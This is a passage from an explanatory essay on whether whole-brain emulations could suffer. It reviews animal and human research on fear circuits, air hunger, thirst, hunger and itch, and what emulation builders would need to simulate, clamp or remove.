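Kang and colleagues also trained mice to freeze at a tone without using a shock, by pairing the tone with light that activated the neurons' connections to the amygdala. Mice also avoided a chamber in which the light came on. This resembles the punishment signal in Wormuth's *Doom* program. In a real mouse, at least, such a signal can have some of the effects of an injury without any damage to the skin. It is unknown whether the mice felt something like pain, fear, or neither.

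The two experiments gave conflicting results on learned fear. Kang and colleagues saw no response in the parabrachial neurons when mice heard a tone they had learned to fear, and blocking the path to the amygdala during this test did not reduce freezing. They suggest the tone may have been too quiet. Pyeon, Cho and colleagues later used a small robot to chase mice at 70 centimetres a second (*Parabrachial CGRP neurons modulate active defensive behavior under a naturalistic threat*, 2025). The neurons' firing rose about fourfold during the chase. It also rose by half in the first second of the warning tone, but that response then faded. So the neurons probably respond to learned warnings, but weakly and briefly.

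The mice fled more when the researchers activated the neurons during the chase, and less when they inhibited them. The robot sometimes bumped into the mice, so part of the threat was physical, but the amount of bumping did not differ significantly between the groups. A hard pinch of the tail activated the neurons more strongly than the robot did, as one would expect if the alarm reflects how severe a threat is.

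In an emulation, input removal would disconnect only some of the alarm's inputs, so signals of sound, smell, taste and illness could still set it off. Silencing the alarm neurons would affect more kinds of distress, including pain, some itch and some fear. Bowen, Chen and colleagues note in *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning* that inactivating these neurons weakens both a mouse's reactions to bodily pain and its ability to form fear memories.

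The intervention would have drawbacks. These neurons help stop a mouse from overeating, which may not matter to an emulation that doesn't need food, but they also make the mouse cautious. Blocking only their output to the amygdala might be worse than leaving them alone. When Kang and colleagues blocked the equivalent thalamic path during shocks, the mice still jumped and froze at each shock but were less afraid the next day. An emulation like this might suffer every time without learning to avoid the cause.

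All of these results come from mice. The same parts of the human brain contain plenty of CGRP, but nobody has silenced these neurons in a person and asked how it felt.

### Defensive states in flies

The nearest thing to a whole-brain emulation is still one of a fly's brain, so it matters whether flies have anything like fear. In 2015, William Gibson and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology put fruit flies in a closed arena and repeatedly passed a shadow over them. The flies ran faster, hopped and occasionally froze. More shadows produced a stronger response, and the flies stayed agitated for some time after the shadows stopped. Shadows also drove feeding flies away from their food, and the flies took longer to come back after more shadows.

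A simple reflex would end soon after the shadow had passed. The researchers concluded that the flies had an internal defensive state, and suggested that it might be analogous to fear in mammals. They modelled this state as a leaky integrator, a quantity that increases with each shadow and drains away in between. If each shadow adds one unit and half of the total drains away before the next, the level just after each of the first three shadows is 1, 1.5 and 1.75. A fly that returns to its food once the level drops to 0.25 would stay away for two intervals after a single shadow, and for nearly three intervals after a series of three shadows.

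This calculation reproduces the persistence and the build-up, yet nobody would say it is afraid. The fly's behaviour is therefore compatible with a feeling but does not establish one. It does show that a fly's response to danger involves more than reflexes, and a fly emulation without the lasting state would be missing part of the animal.

Current brain models probably lack a lasting state of fear, since most leave out the slower chemical signals that might sustain one. Eon's virtual fly may turn away from something, but turning away alone would not reproduce the agitation that Gibson's flies showed.

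### Defensive circuits and conscious fear

Scientists disagree about whether any of these animal experiments are about fear. *The Biology of Fear* (Adolphs, 2013) describes one side's view that the word cannot properly apply to animals because we cannot know whether they feel afraid.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine developed this objection in 2016, when they proposed that the brain has two systems for dealing with threats. One consists of defensive circuits, including those of the amygdala, which detect danger and control freezing, flight and changes in heart rate. In their view, this system works unconsciously, and the conscious feeling of fear comes from a second system, mainly in the cortex, that also supports attention and working memory and interprets what is happening to the person. They argue partly from evidence that a threatening picture shown too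 briefly to see can activate the amygdala and make the palms sweat even though the person reports no fear. They also think the distinction explains why drugs that make rats less timid often do little for anxious patients.

Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington replied that the evidence does not require two systems, and that the circuit that produces defensive behaviour can also produce the feeling of fear. They worried that making verbal reports the standard for fear would cut psychiatry off from animal research. Panksepp had long held the stronger view that raw emotional feelings arise in old regions beneath the cortex. He pointed out that animals will work to stop electrical stimulation of the periaqueductal grey, which would be odd if the stimulation felt like nothing. LeDoux could answer that animals can learn to avoid a stimulus without being conscious of it.

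S.M. is a difficult case for any simple version of either view. She showed neither defensive behaviour nor fear when faced with snakes, as one would expect if the feeling depends on the defensive state, and Feinstein and colleagues interpret her case this way. But she panicked when she inhaled carbon dioxide. This is consistent with the view of LeDoux and Pine, who never located the feeling in the amygdala, and largely consistent with Panksepp's, because her brainstem is intact. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* reports that people given carbon dioxide can feel its effects, and show bodily arousal, without the defensive behaviour that the amygdala coordinates. The feeling can therefore occur without that behaviour, but this does not settle where the feeling arises, because the patients who felt fear during midbrain stimulation also had a working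 cortex, which might have turned the activity into a feeling.

### What an emulation would need to be afraid

To reproduce the defensive circuits, an emulation's builders would have to know which cells release CGRP and what it does to the cells that receive it. They would also have to reproduce the slower signals that keep an animal on alert after the danger has gone. The circuits would need input too, such as sights and sounds from a virtual world or signals about a simulated heart and lungs. An emulation without senses or a body could still fear something it remembered or imagined, if it included enough of the brain.

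If LeDoux and Pine are right, this circuitry would let an emulated mouse freeze and flee but would not by itself make it feel afraid. To feel afraid, the mouse would also need the cortical system, in a form capable of conscious experience, and it is unclear how much of that system mice have. Emulating only a brainstem and an amygdala would then carry little risk of causing fear. On Panksepp's view, however, it might be one of the cruellest things a laboratory could do, because the emulation could feel terror without being able to understand it or tell anyone.

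The disagreement matters much less for a faithful emulation of a whole human brain, which would have both the defensive circuits and the cortex. If such an emulation can be conscious, both sides should expect it to be capable of fear.

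## Air hunger, thirst and hunger

Concentrated carbon dioxide made S.M. panic within seconds, but a far smaller rise in the gas can make people suffer if they can't breathe more deeply. This feeling, which physiologists call air hunger, is the urge to breathe that becomes intolerable at the end of a long breath-hold. Some patients with heart or lung disease feel it every day. Like thirst and hunger for food, it begins with sensors that track what the body needs, separate from the nociceptors that respond to injury.

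An emulation runs on electricity and doesn't need air, water or food. But a faithful emulation would include the circuits that produce air hunger, thirst and hunger, and a simulated body, or a substitute for one, would supply their inputs. If those inputs were wrong, the emulation could feel that it was suffocating when nothing threatened it.

### How air hunger arises

The body constantly makes carbon dioxide and gets rid of it by breathing. Sensors called chemoreceptors, in the brainstem and certain arteries, respond when carbon dioxide in the blood rises, oxygen falls or the blood becomes more acidic. The brainstem then sends a stronger command to the breathing muscles.

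On the leading account, the brainstem also sends a copy of this command, called a corollary discharge, to the forebrain. Stretch receptors fire as the lungs inflate, and the vagus nerve carries their signals to the brainstem. Parshall, Schwartzstein and colleagues (2012), in *An Official American Thoracic Society Statement*, explain that air hunger intensifies when the drive to breathe, the outgoing command and the feedback are out of balance. A runner's brainstem commands much more breathing than usual, but her lungs fill to match, so she notices the effort without feeling suffocated. If someone held a pillow over her face, the command would keep rising while her lungs stopped filling, and she would feel the mismatch as air hunger.

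Anyone can observe the effect of the lungs on air hunger by holding their breath. The first big breath afterwards brings great relief, although carbon dioxide in the blood is still too high, as the textbook chapter *Dyspnea* notes. *Air Hunger* (Banzett, Lansing and Binks, 2021) describes a more extreme demonstration from 1994. A volunteer held a breath for as long as possible, took five breaths of a mixture with 7.5 percent carbon dioxide and only 8.2 percent oxygen, and then held another. The five breaths raised carbon dioxide and lowered oxygen in the blood, yet they relieved the discomfort enough for a second breath-hold.

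Patients with nerve damage helped researchers work out which receptors bring this relief. In one experiment, people with complete spinal cord injuries at the top of the neck felt moderate air hunger when researchers raised their carbon dioxide levels. Larger breaths from a ventilator relieved it, although these people presumably feel nothing from the chest wall. People with transplanted hearts and lungs, who have normal feeling in the chest wall but few if any working nerves in the new lungs, got less relief.

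The people with spinal injuries also provide some of the best human evidence about input removal. Their brains receive no nociceptor signals from the skin and muscles of the arms, legs and trunk, but they can still feel air hunger. Their input removal is incomplete, because the vagus nerve and the nerves from the face still work. However, the sensors that detect carbon dioxide are not nociceptors, so silencing the remaining nociceptors would probably not prevent air hunger.

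### Paralysed volunteers

From the 1960s, many physiologists thought that air hunger came from the breathing muscles, when the brain detected that they were not doing the work it had commanded. Volunteers paralysed with curare, a drug that stops nerves from activating muscles, had tolerated long breath-holds, which seemed to support this view.

In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990) studied air hunger in four volunteers who were completely paralysed but fully awake. A ventilator kept the size and rate of their breaths constant and gave them plenty of oxygen, while the researchers secretly varied the carbon dioxide. The volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds. They felt little or no air hunger when the carbon dioxide in their exhaled breath was at a median of 35 torr (a unit of pressure),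 but all four reported severe air hunger at a median of 44 torr. They had given similar ratings at almost the same levels before the paralysis, and said afterwards that the feeling was essentially the same.

The normal carbon dioxide level is about 40 torr, and even a small rise is very distressing when breathing cannot increase. Some of the volunteers were the researchers themselves and may have had expectations about the result, but they did not know when the carbon dioxide would change. An independent laboratory in Australia later got the same result. An emulated brain with no muscles would be in much the same position as these volunteers, so leaving out the muscles would not protect it from air hunger.

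*Air Hunger* describes another experiment, in which partially paralysed volunteers deliberately breathed about 30 litres a minute, several times the resting amount, while researchers kept their carbon dioxide normal. Breathing felt like much harder work, but they reported no air hunger. When extra carbon dioxide drove the same amount of breathing, air hunger rose along with the effort. Air hunger therefore seems to depend more on the automatic command from the brainstem than on the voluntary command from the cortex. An emulation that tried to take a deep breath and found it had no chest might be alarmed, but the attempt alone probably wouldn't make it feel suffocated.

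### Children who do not feel air hunger

People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare disorder associated with mutations in the gene PHOX2B, are born without the normal response to carbon dioxide. *Does the Supplementary Motor Area Keep Patients with Ondine's Curse Syndrome Breathing* explains that, in animals, these mutations disrupt the development of a brainstem region needed to sense carbon dioxide. Most patients breathe almost normally while awake but too little while asleep, so they depend on a ventilator at night.

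Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*, studied five patients aged 8 to 17 with this condition. They felt no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or held their breath as long as they could, which was much longer than other children their age could. But all three who exercised hard reported something like shortness of breath.

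Shea and colleagues offered two explanations. Chemoreceptors might send signals to the forebrain by a route that bypasses the breathing centres, in which case the breathlessness of exercise must come from elsewhere, such as the limbs. Or both feelings might come from the brainstem's command to breathe, which in these children rises during exercise but not in response to carbon dioxide. Experiments on cats support the second explanation. In a paralysed cat without a cortex, cells in the thalamus became much more active once the brainstem's command to breathe passed a certain strength. How this command would reach the cortex is still uncertain. *Respiration-Driven Brain Oscillations in Emotional Cognition* notes that the cells that generate the breathing rhythm have no direct connections to the neocortex, and mentions the thalamus as one possible relay.

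Silencing the brainstem's breathing command might not prevent air hunger in an emulation if chemoreceptors have their own route to the forebrain. Imitating the children's insensitivity to carbon dioxide should work on either explanation, but it is a different intervention from silencing nociceptors.

### Air hunger and anxiety

Air hunger feels worse than the effort of breathing. Healthy volunteers had a much stronger emotional response to the most air hunger they could tolerate than to the hardest breathing work they could manage. *Dyspnea* reports that people also find air hunger more threatening and worrying than pain of the same intensity. Among 156 hospital patients, more severe breathing discomfort was more often described as air hunger.

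Anxiety increases the brainstem's drive to breathe. This increases air hunger, which causes more anxiety. People with anxiety disorders can therefore feel severe air hunger even if their heart and lungs seem normal.

Brain imaging shows activity in the insula, and often in the amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex, during breathing discomfort. Affect removal aimed at these regions might therefore weaken air hunger. *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma* describes three patients with tumours in the insula who were less sensitive to breathlessness.

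### Morphine in the laboratory and the clinic

In *Using Laboratory Models to Test Treatment*, Banzett, Adams and colleagues (2011) injected six healthy volunteers with morphine on one day and a placebo on another, without telling them which was which. The morphine dose was about 5 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. The researchers then restricted the volunteers' breathing and raised their carbon dioxide. They found that morphine brought substantial relief but reduced the drive to breathe by a smaller amount. So the drug probably does more than weaken the brainstem's command to breathe, and *Dyspnea* suggests that it acts on both the sensation and its unpleasantness.

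In an earlier experiment, codeine did not help volunteers who breathed against a heavy resistance. They could still get enough air, so they felt effort with little air hunger. If opioids relieve only air hunger, they may do little for patients whose breathlessness is mostly effort.

Larger clinical trials have been disappointing. *Effect of regular low-dose extended-release morphine on chronic breathlessness* (Ekström, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes the BEAMS trial of 156 Australians with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that makes it hard to breathe out. For a week, the patients took 8 or 16 milligrams of slow-release morphine a day, or a placebo. On a scale from 0 to 10, both doses reduced their worst breathlessness by only 0.3 points more than the placebo. The 95 percent confidence intervals allowed for a benefit of at most 1.0 point, less than the 1.1 points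 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest improvement that would matter to patients. After three weeks, when some patients were taking as much as 32 milligrams a day, they also did not walk significantly more. According to Medical Xpress (2022), Ekström concluded that he and his colleagues could not generally recommend morphine for chronic breathlessness.

*Morphine for chronic breathlessness (MABEL) in the UK*, by Johnson, Williams and colleagues, reports results from 140 patients with heart or lung disease who took 5 to 10 milligrams of slow-release morphine or a placebo twice a day for 56 days. After four weeks, average scores for worst breathlessness were 6.19 with morphine and 6.10 with placebo. Morphine did reduce coughing by the end of the trial. The morphine group had 15 serious adverse events and the placebo group had three.

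It is not clear why the laboratory result did not hold in patients. The volunteers received an injection, which has a stronger effect than the same dose by mouth, and their discomfort was almost pure air hunger, whereas patients usually feel a mixture of sensations. Patients might also respond to relief by being more active until they are as breathless as before. The step counts from BEAMS don't support this explanation, though MABEL found a small increase in activity that was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

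Opioids have worked better in some studies of sicker patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on Opioid Management of Dyspnea* pooled seven trials in people with cancer and found that opioids reduced breathlessness by 0.44 standard deviations, a modest improvement. *Low dose of morphine to relieve dyspnea in acute respiratory failure* describes a trial with 22 intensive-care patients. Four hours after the initial injections, median breathlessness was 18 out of 100 with morphine and 50 with placebo, but the groups did not differ significantly over the first 24 hours. More patients in the morphine group later needed a breathing tube.

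If an emulation did not need to breathe, a simulated opioid could not endanger it by slowing its breathing. But the trials give little reason to expect lasting relief from the drug, and a programmer could remove the cause of the air hunger, which doctors often cannot do.

### Thirst neurons and hunger neurons

Thirst begins when the blood becomes too salty or there is too little of it. Cells near the front of the hypothalamus, in places where substances in the blood can easily reach the brain, detect the rise in salt. They send signals to a neighbouring group of neurons called the median preoptic nucleus. This process doesn't require nociceptors or a dry mouth.

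In 2017, William Allen and colleagues at Stanford University used a genetic method to label the neurons in this nucleus that became active when mice had gone without water. When they then activated those neurons with light, mice that had drunk all they wanted began to drink again, and pressed a lever for water more often when the light flashed faster. In another test, pressing the lever paused the light but produced no water, and the mice learned to press it just to stop the activity.

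The best-known hunger neurons are in the arcuate nucleus, also in the hypothalamus. Researchers call them AgRP neurons, after agouti-related peptide, one of the molecules they release. Hormones that reflect the body's energy reserves affect their activity, which rises when an animal has not eaten. In 2015, Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues activated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice and found that the mice avoided places and flavours they had experienced during the activation. Hungry mice came to prefer places and flavours associated with silencing these neurons. Activating thirst neurons also made mice avoid things.

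Betley and colleagues concluded that AgRP neurons produce an unpleasant signal and that animals learn to do whatever reduces it. But they found that these neurons quickly became less active when a hungry mouse detected food, before it had eaten anything. If hunger is unpleasant because these neurons are active, it is odd that the mouse goes on to eat a whole meal after their activity has dropped.

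In 2016, Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues activated AgRP neurons briefly before giving mice any food, and the mice ate intensely for tens of minutes after the activation had ended. The researchers argued that hunger works mainly by making food more rewarding. Both accounts may be partly true, as they are for people, who can enjoy being hungry while dinner is in the oven. But Betley's experiments are more relevant to an emulation with no food, because a mouse that can't eat gets none of the extra reward and still avoids AgRP activity.

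### Hunger and lasting pain

Amber Alhadeff, Betley and colleagues reported in 2018 that hunger also suppresses some kinds of pain. They injected formalin, an irritant, into a paw of each mouse. This causes a few minutes of immediate pain and then a longer period of inflammatory pain, in which the mouse licks its paw. Mice that had not eaten for 24 hours reacted normally at first but licked much less during the later period. They also responded normally to brief painful heat, so they could still feel injury.

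The researchers traced the effect to AgRP neurons that connect to the parabrachial nucleus, the brainstem relay for alarm signals. Activating these connections in well-fed mice reduced the inflammatory pain about as much as hunger or a painkiller did. The neurons release neuropeptide Y, which acts on a receptor in the relay. In 2025, Nitsan Goldstein and colleagues reported that thirst and signs of a predator also reduce lasting pain through cells with this receptor.

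Something similar may happen with air hunger in people. *Interactions Between Dyspnea and the Brain Processing of Nociceptive Stimuli* reports that volunteers' brains responded less to painful laser pulses while the volunteers were short of air. The researchers avoided asking the volunteers to concentrate on their breathing, because attention affects these responses, but the feeling of suffocation is hard to ignore.

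The interaction makes a quiet emulated mouse hard to interpret. If it stopped licking a sore paw, the researchers might conclude that their simulated painkiller was working when the mouse was in fact starving. Feeding it could then make the pain worse, unless they had also silenced its nociceptors.

### A formula for drive

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a mathematical account of such needs in 2014. They describe the body as a set of variables, such as its temperature and its stores of water and energy, each with a set point at which the body works best. Drive is a measure of how far all the variables together are from their set points:

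D = (Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of a variable, sᵢ is its set point, and Σ sums the terms for all the variables. n and m control how steeply drive grows. If both are 2, drive is the straight-line distance from the set points. An action's reward is how much it reduces drive, so water is much more rewarding to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk.

Suppose an emulated woman has a simulated body with only two variables, water and energy, each with a set point of 100. One morning her water is at 97 and her energy is at 96. Her drive is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. Breakfast brings her energy back to 100, so her drive falls to 3 and the reward is 2.

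Now suppose the programmers included food in her virtual house but forgot to connect the taps to the water variable. The variable falls by one unit an hour until it reaches zero, the lowest value the program allows. She eats normally, and her energy is 96 before each breakfast.

| Breakfast | Water | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 97 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
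| One day later | 73 | 27.3 | 27.0 | 0.3 |
| Five days later | 0 | 100.1 | 100.0 | 0.1 |

Her drive grows about twentyfold, and the same breakfast becomes almost worthless to her. A living person would probably die after several days without water, which would end the thirst. The emulation's water would stay at zero and its drive at about 100 for as long as the program ran.

Keramati and Gutkin wrote the formula to explain what animals learn and choose, so a drive of 100 need not feel 20 times as bad as a drive of 5. The formula's set points are also fixed, while a real brain may adapt. *Air Hunger* describes four ventilator patients who were used to a carbon dioxide level of only 27 torr. Researchers raised it to 41 torr over one to three days, and the patients' air hunger adapted to the new level. Thirst may not adapt the same way, but this is a reason to doubt that every permanent deficit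 would always feel as bad as it did at first.

### Default values in a simulated body

Disconnected taps are easy to notice because the emulation could complain about them. It would be harder to notice a missing signal that nobody had thought about. Programs often set missing variables to zero, which looks neutral but may correspond to an emergency.

| Signal left at zero | Bodily state it matches | Likely effect |
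|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the blood | Far too much breathing | Little urge to breathe |
| Oxygen in the blood | Suffocation | Severe air hunger |
| Stretch of the lungs | No breath coming in | Air hunger, if the brainstem still commands breathing |
| Saltiness of the blood | Far too much water | No thirst |
| Leptin, a hormone from fat | No fat reserves | Constant hunger |

In 1997, researchers in Cambridge described two severely obese young cousins who were constantly hungry because they could not make working leptin, a hormone that acts on the brain to restrain appetite. Two years later, Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues reported that daily leptin injections had greatly reduced one cousin's appetite. An otherwise sound emulation that lacked this hormone might also be ravenous, and eating virtual food would not help for long.

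The effect of zero lung stretch with normal carbon dioxide is harder to predict. The brainstem would command quiet breathing but never receive a signal that the lungs had filled. In an experiment on cats, a midbrain neuron was silent while a ventilator inflated the lungs and active when the ventilator stopped. After the researchers cut both vagus nerves, the neuron was active even when the lungs were moving. If such neurons contribute to air hunger, as researchers in this field suspect, an emulation without lung signals might feel a constant urge to breathe. Zero stretch might also resemble a collapsed airway. *A vagal reflex evoked by airway closure* describes how airway sensory nerves can trigger gasps that reopen the airways.

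Missing lung signals may not be enough to cause air hunger. People with transplanted lungs lose most of the nerve supply to their lungs, at least at first, yet many breathe comfortably at rest. But they still have signals from the chest wall, which an emulation without a body would lack. Nobody has tested what happens when both kinds of signal are missing and carbon dioxide is normal. Carbon dioxide builds up in any living person who stops breathing, so researchers would have to remove it from the blood with a machine.

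A more realistic simulation could make air hunger worse. If the program calculated the carbon dioxide level from lung movement, and the lungs never moved, the level would keep rising. Very high carbon dioxide makes a person unconscious, but an emulation might stay awake unless its builders had also modelled the gas's effect on neurons.

Intensive-care doctors face a similar problem when they set a ventilator. Worsham, Banzett and Schwartzstein (2021), in *Dyspnea, Acute Respiratory Failure, Psychological Trauma, and Post-ICU Mental Health*, warn that small breaths during ventilation can cause air hunger, which may be psychologically traumatic. Small breaths are often justified because they protect injured lungs, but programmers could not justify air hunger in an emulation this way, because it has no lungs to injure.

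### Supplying the right inputs

One way to prevent these deficits is to simulate enough of the body to respond to the brain's commands and send signals back. *Control of breathing by interacting pontine and pulmonary feedback loops* describes a computer model of the brainstem's breathing circuits connected to simplified lungs. The simulated neurons that would drive the diaphragm inflate the lungs, which activates stretch receptors that send signals back to the brainstem. The model is far too small to be an emulated brain, but it suggests that the missing lung signals may not be hard to supply.

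The emulation may not need to control its own breaths to relieve air hunger. *Self-Control and External Control of Mechanical Ventilation Give Equal Air Hunger Relief* (Bloch-Salisbury et al., 1998) found that larger breaths relieved air hunger equally well whether the person on the ventilator or the experimenter controlled them. The participants included patients who depended on ventilators. A programmer could therefore inflate the virtual lungs on a timer, if the breaths were large enough.

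The other way is to clamp a variable, or hold it at its set point whatever the emulation does. If water stays at 100, its contribution to drive is always zero. Clamping blood saltiness, leptin and carbon dioxide would take little computing power and would protect an emulation that had no virtual food, water or lungs. But the right value might differ between people. If researchers emulated one of the ventilator patients who were used to 27 torr and set carbon dioxide to a textbook value of 40, the emulation might feel severe air hunger from the moment it started.

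Clamping also has a drawback. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, reward comes from reducing drive, so an emulation with no drive cannot get that reward. The widow in her virtual house would never be thirsty, so she would get no relief from her first cup of tea in the morning, though she might still enjoy the taste and the routine. If she wanted to keep her appetite, the programmers could let the variables drift a little below their set points and make sure food and water always restored them.

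Holding carbon dioxide constant may not prevent air hunger in an emulation that can be frightened. If an emulated woman hears that the computers running her will be switched off, her anxiety will strengthen her brainstem's command to breathe. If a timer keeps giving her the same quiet breaths, her virtual lungs will deliver less than the brainstem commands, and she may begin to feel short of air. Larger breaths would relieve her, so the lungs should respond to the command even though she doesn't need oxygen.

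## Itch

Silencing an emulation's nociceptors could make itch worse, whereas it would leave the forms of suffering discussed so far roughly unchanged. Pain signals help suppress itch in the spinal cord, which is partly why scratching brings relief. Mice that have lost part of their pain signal can scratch until they damage their skin.

### Living with chronic itch

In 1660, the German physician Samuel Hafenreffer defined itch as an unpleasant sensation that provokes the desire to scratch, and doctors still use his definition. Most itches are trivial, but some last for months or years. The most common cause of chronic itch is eczema, which affects roughly one person in ten. Kidney failure, liver disease and nerve damage can also cause it.

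In 2011, dermatologists at Emory University asked 73 people with chronic itch how much of their remaining lives they would give up to be rid of it. The average answer was 13 percent. The researchers asked people with chronic pain the same question and concluded that the two conditions may be comparably burdensome. The answers suggest that chronic itch is a serious burden, though people might give up less time if the trade were real.

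Itch also disrupts sleep. A 2006 international study of over 18,000 dialysis patients found that 42 percent had moderate to extreme itch. These patients were more likely to sleep badly and be depressed, and their risk of death was 17 percent higher. The extra risk was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took sleep quality into account, so poor sleep may explain much of it.

### How pain suppresses itch

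When a mosquito bites, immune cells called mast cells release histamine, which activates thin nerve fibres in the skin. *Opioidergic Signaling* explains that these itch fibres carry the molecular markers of nociceptors, the fibres that signal pain, so researchers count them as a subgroup of nociceptors. Many of them have TRPV1, a channel that opens in response to heat and to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot.

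*The cell biology of acute itch* describes the selectivity model, one explanation for why a burn hurts instead of itching even though itch fibres also respond to painful things. In this model, a histamine injection activates mainly the small group of itch fibres, and the person feels itch. A burn activates these fibres along with a much larger number of other nociceptors, which suppress the itch signal in the spinal cord.

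Itch and pain signals take partly separate routes once they reach the dorsal horn. In 2007, Yan-Gang Sun and Zhou-Feng Chen at Washington University in St. Louis studied mice without the gastrin-releasing peptide receptor (GRPR), which certain dorsal horn neurons use to receive itch signals. The mice scratched less in response to itch-causing substances but reacted normally to pain. Two years later, Sun, Chen and colleagues killed the neurons themselves by attaching a poison to bombesin, which binds to the receptor, so that only cells with the receptor took in the poison. According to *Molecular signaling and targets from itch*, this "practically extinguished" scratching, whether or not the itch-causing substance worked through histamine. The mice still responded normally to painful stimuli.

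Later work has mostly supported this separation. *Chemogenetic inhibition of Grpr- and/or Npff-expressing spinal neurons in mice*, published in 2026, reports that temporarily silencing these neurons suppressed itch caused by the malaria drug chloroquine but had no detectable effect on signs of pain after a nerve injury. But there are exceptions. *Function of gastrin-releasing peptide receptors in ocular itch transmission* found that killing the equivalent neurons in the lower brainstem reduced eye itch from chloroquine but not from histamine.

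Other dorsal horn cells inhibit the itch neurons. In 2010, Sarah Ross and colleagues reported that mice lacking the gene Bhlhb5 lose a group of inhibitory interneurons, local cells that reduce the activity of their neighbours. The mice scratched so much that they developed skin lesions. But they had lacked the cells since early in development, which might have changed the wiring of their spinal cords. Kardon and colleagues therefore temporarily switched off the same kind of cell in mice that had developed normally, and itch still increased (*Dynorphin Acts as a Neuromodulator to Inhibit Itch in the Dorsal Horn*, 2014).

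These inhibitory cells release dynorphin, one of the body's own opioids, which acts on the kappa-opioid receptor. They also release two faster inhibitory transmitters. Scratching, pain and cooling can all activate them, according to the 2023 review *Itch*. When a man scratches a mosquito bite, his nociceptors release the transmitter glutamate in the dorsal horn. The glutamate activates the inhibitory cells, which suppress the itch neurons, and the bite bothers him less for a while.

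Not every painful stimulus suppresses itch. In *Itch induced by peripheral mu opioid receptors is dependent on TRPV1-expressing neurons*, mice scratched after an opioid was injected into their skin. An earlier injection of capsaicin prevented the scratching, but mustard oil did not, even though the mice seemed to find it about as painful. The suppression may therefore depend on which nociceptors fire as well as how much the stimulus hurts.

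### Nociceptors without glutamate

Two teams tested what happens when this suppression loses its input, and published their results in the same 2010 issue of the journal *Neuron*. Each team disabled the gene for VGLUT2, a protein that loads glutamate into the packets from which a nerve cell releases it. A nociceptor without VGLUT2 still fires when something damages the skin and still carries the impulse to the spinal cord, but it releases little or no glutamate there.

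Lagerström, Rogoz and colleagues (2010), in *VGLUT2-Dependent Sensory Neurons in the TRPV1 Population Regulate Pain and Itch*, removed VGLUT2 from a group of sensory neurons that only partly overlaps with those that have the TRPV1 channel. The mice responded less to painful heat than normal mice but scratched far more, and the adults developed skin lesions as a result. Antihistamines reduced the scratching, and so did deleting the itch receptor GRPR.

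In *VGLUT2-dependent Glutamate Release from Nociceptors Is Required to Sense Pain*, Liu, Abdel Samad and colleagues (2010) removed VGLUT2 mainly from nociceptors with Nav1.8, another sodium channel. The mice reacted less to heat, pressure, inflammation and nerve injury. They scratched more than usual when injected with substances that cause itch, and they scratched and developed skin lesions even without injections. Capsaicin made them scratch, whereas it made their normal littermates behave as if in pain. Adding capsaicin to an itch-causing substance masks the itch in normal mice, but it did not in these mice.

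Skin damage alone would be poor evidence of stronger itch. Pain normally makes an animal stop scratching, so a mouse that feels less pain could injure itself while scratching an ordinary itch. The mice also scratched more often, and an antihistamine helped. These results are better evidence because less pain would not by itself explain them.

In a similar experiment at the US National Institutes of Health, MacDonald, Balaji and Chesler found only a modest loss of pain (*Nociceptors use multiple neurotransmitters to drive pain*, 2025). Mice without VGLUT2 in their TRPV1 nociceptors responded almost normally to cold and vigorously, though after a delay, to capsaicin. They were less sensitive to heat, and they did injure themselves. The researchers also disabled an enzyme that nociceptors need to make most of their neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that they release alongside glutamate.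 Mice with both changes lost nearly all their responses to acute pain.

These mice also injured themselves more severely than mice with either change alone, although MacDonald and colleagues call this anecdotal. This self-injury never occurred in mice whose nociceptors the researchers had killed, though those mice were about equally insensitive to pain. MacDonald and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from a group of itch cells whose neuropeptides don't depend on the disabled enzyme. If they are right, the harm comes from removing pain while leaving some of the itch signal in place.

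| What researchers removed in mice | Responses to pain | Scratching or self-injury |
|---|---|---|
| Glutamate release from nociceptors | Reduced | More scratching, with skin lesions |
| Glutamate and most neuropeptides from nociceptors | Almost abolished | Severe self-injury (anecdotal) |
| The nociceptors themselves | Almost abolished | No such self-injury |
| GRPR neurons in the spinal cord | Normal | Much less scratching |

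The effect of removing a molecule depends on which cells lose it. *Glutamate in primary afferents is required for itch transmission* reports that one group of itch fibres needs glutamate to pass on its signal. Removing glutamate from those fibres reduces itch, but removing it from a broad population of nociceptors increases itch.

### A two-channel example

Simple arithmetic shows how removing pain can release itch. Suppose that

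itch output = itch input − w × pain input

where w is the strength of the inhibitory interneurons, and the output cannot fall below zero. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

An emulated man has eczema on his virtual skin, which sends a steady itch input of 6. His w is 0.5. The eczema is a little sore, so his pain input is 2 while he sits still. It is 8 while he scratches. A programmer then sets his pain input to zero.

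| | Pain input before | Itch output before | Itch output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 2 | 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 6 |
| Scratching | 8 | 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 | 6 |

His itch at rest rises only from 5 to 6, but scratching, which used to reduce it to 2, now has no effect. He may keep scratching for a long time in search of relief, and nothing hurts enough to make him stop. Something like this could be happening in the mice.

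If the programmer had silenced the man's itch fibres too, his itch input and output would both be zero. Someone with healthy skin would also have an itch input of zero, so removing that person's pain would release no itch. Setting w to zero would give the man the same itch of 6 but leave his pain intact, roughly as in the mice that Ross and colleagues studied.

The formula leaves out other things that suppress itch. *Identification of VGLUT3-expressing LTMRs-recruited spinal circuits for itch inhibition* reports that mice injected with histamine or chloroquine scratched less when researchers used light to activate a group of sensory nerves that includes gentle-touch fibres. If the emulated man could still feel touch, rubbing his skin might give him some relief.

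### Why opioids cause itch

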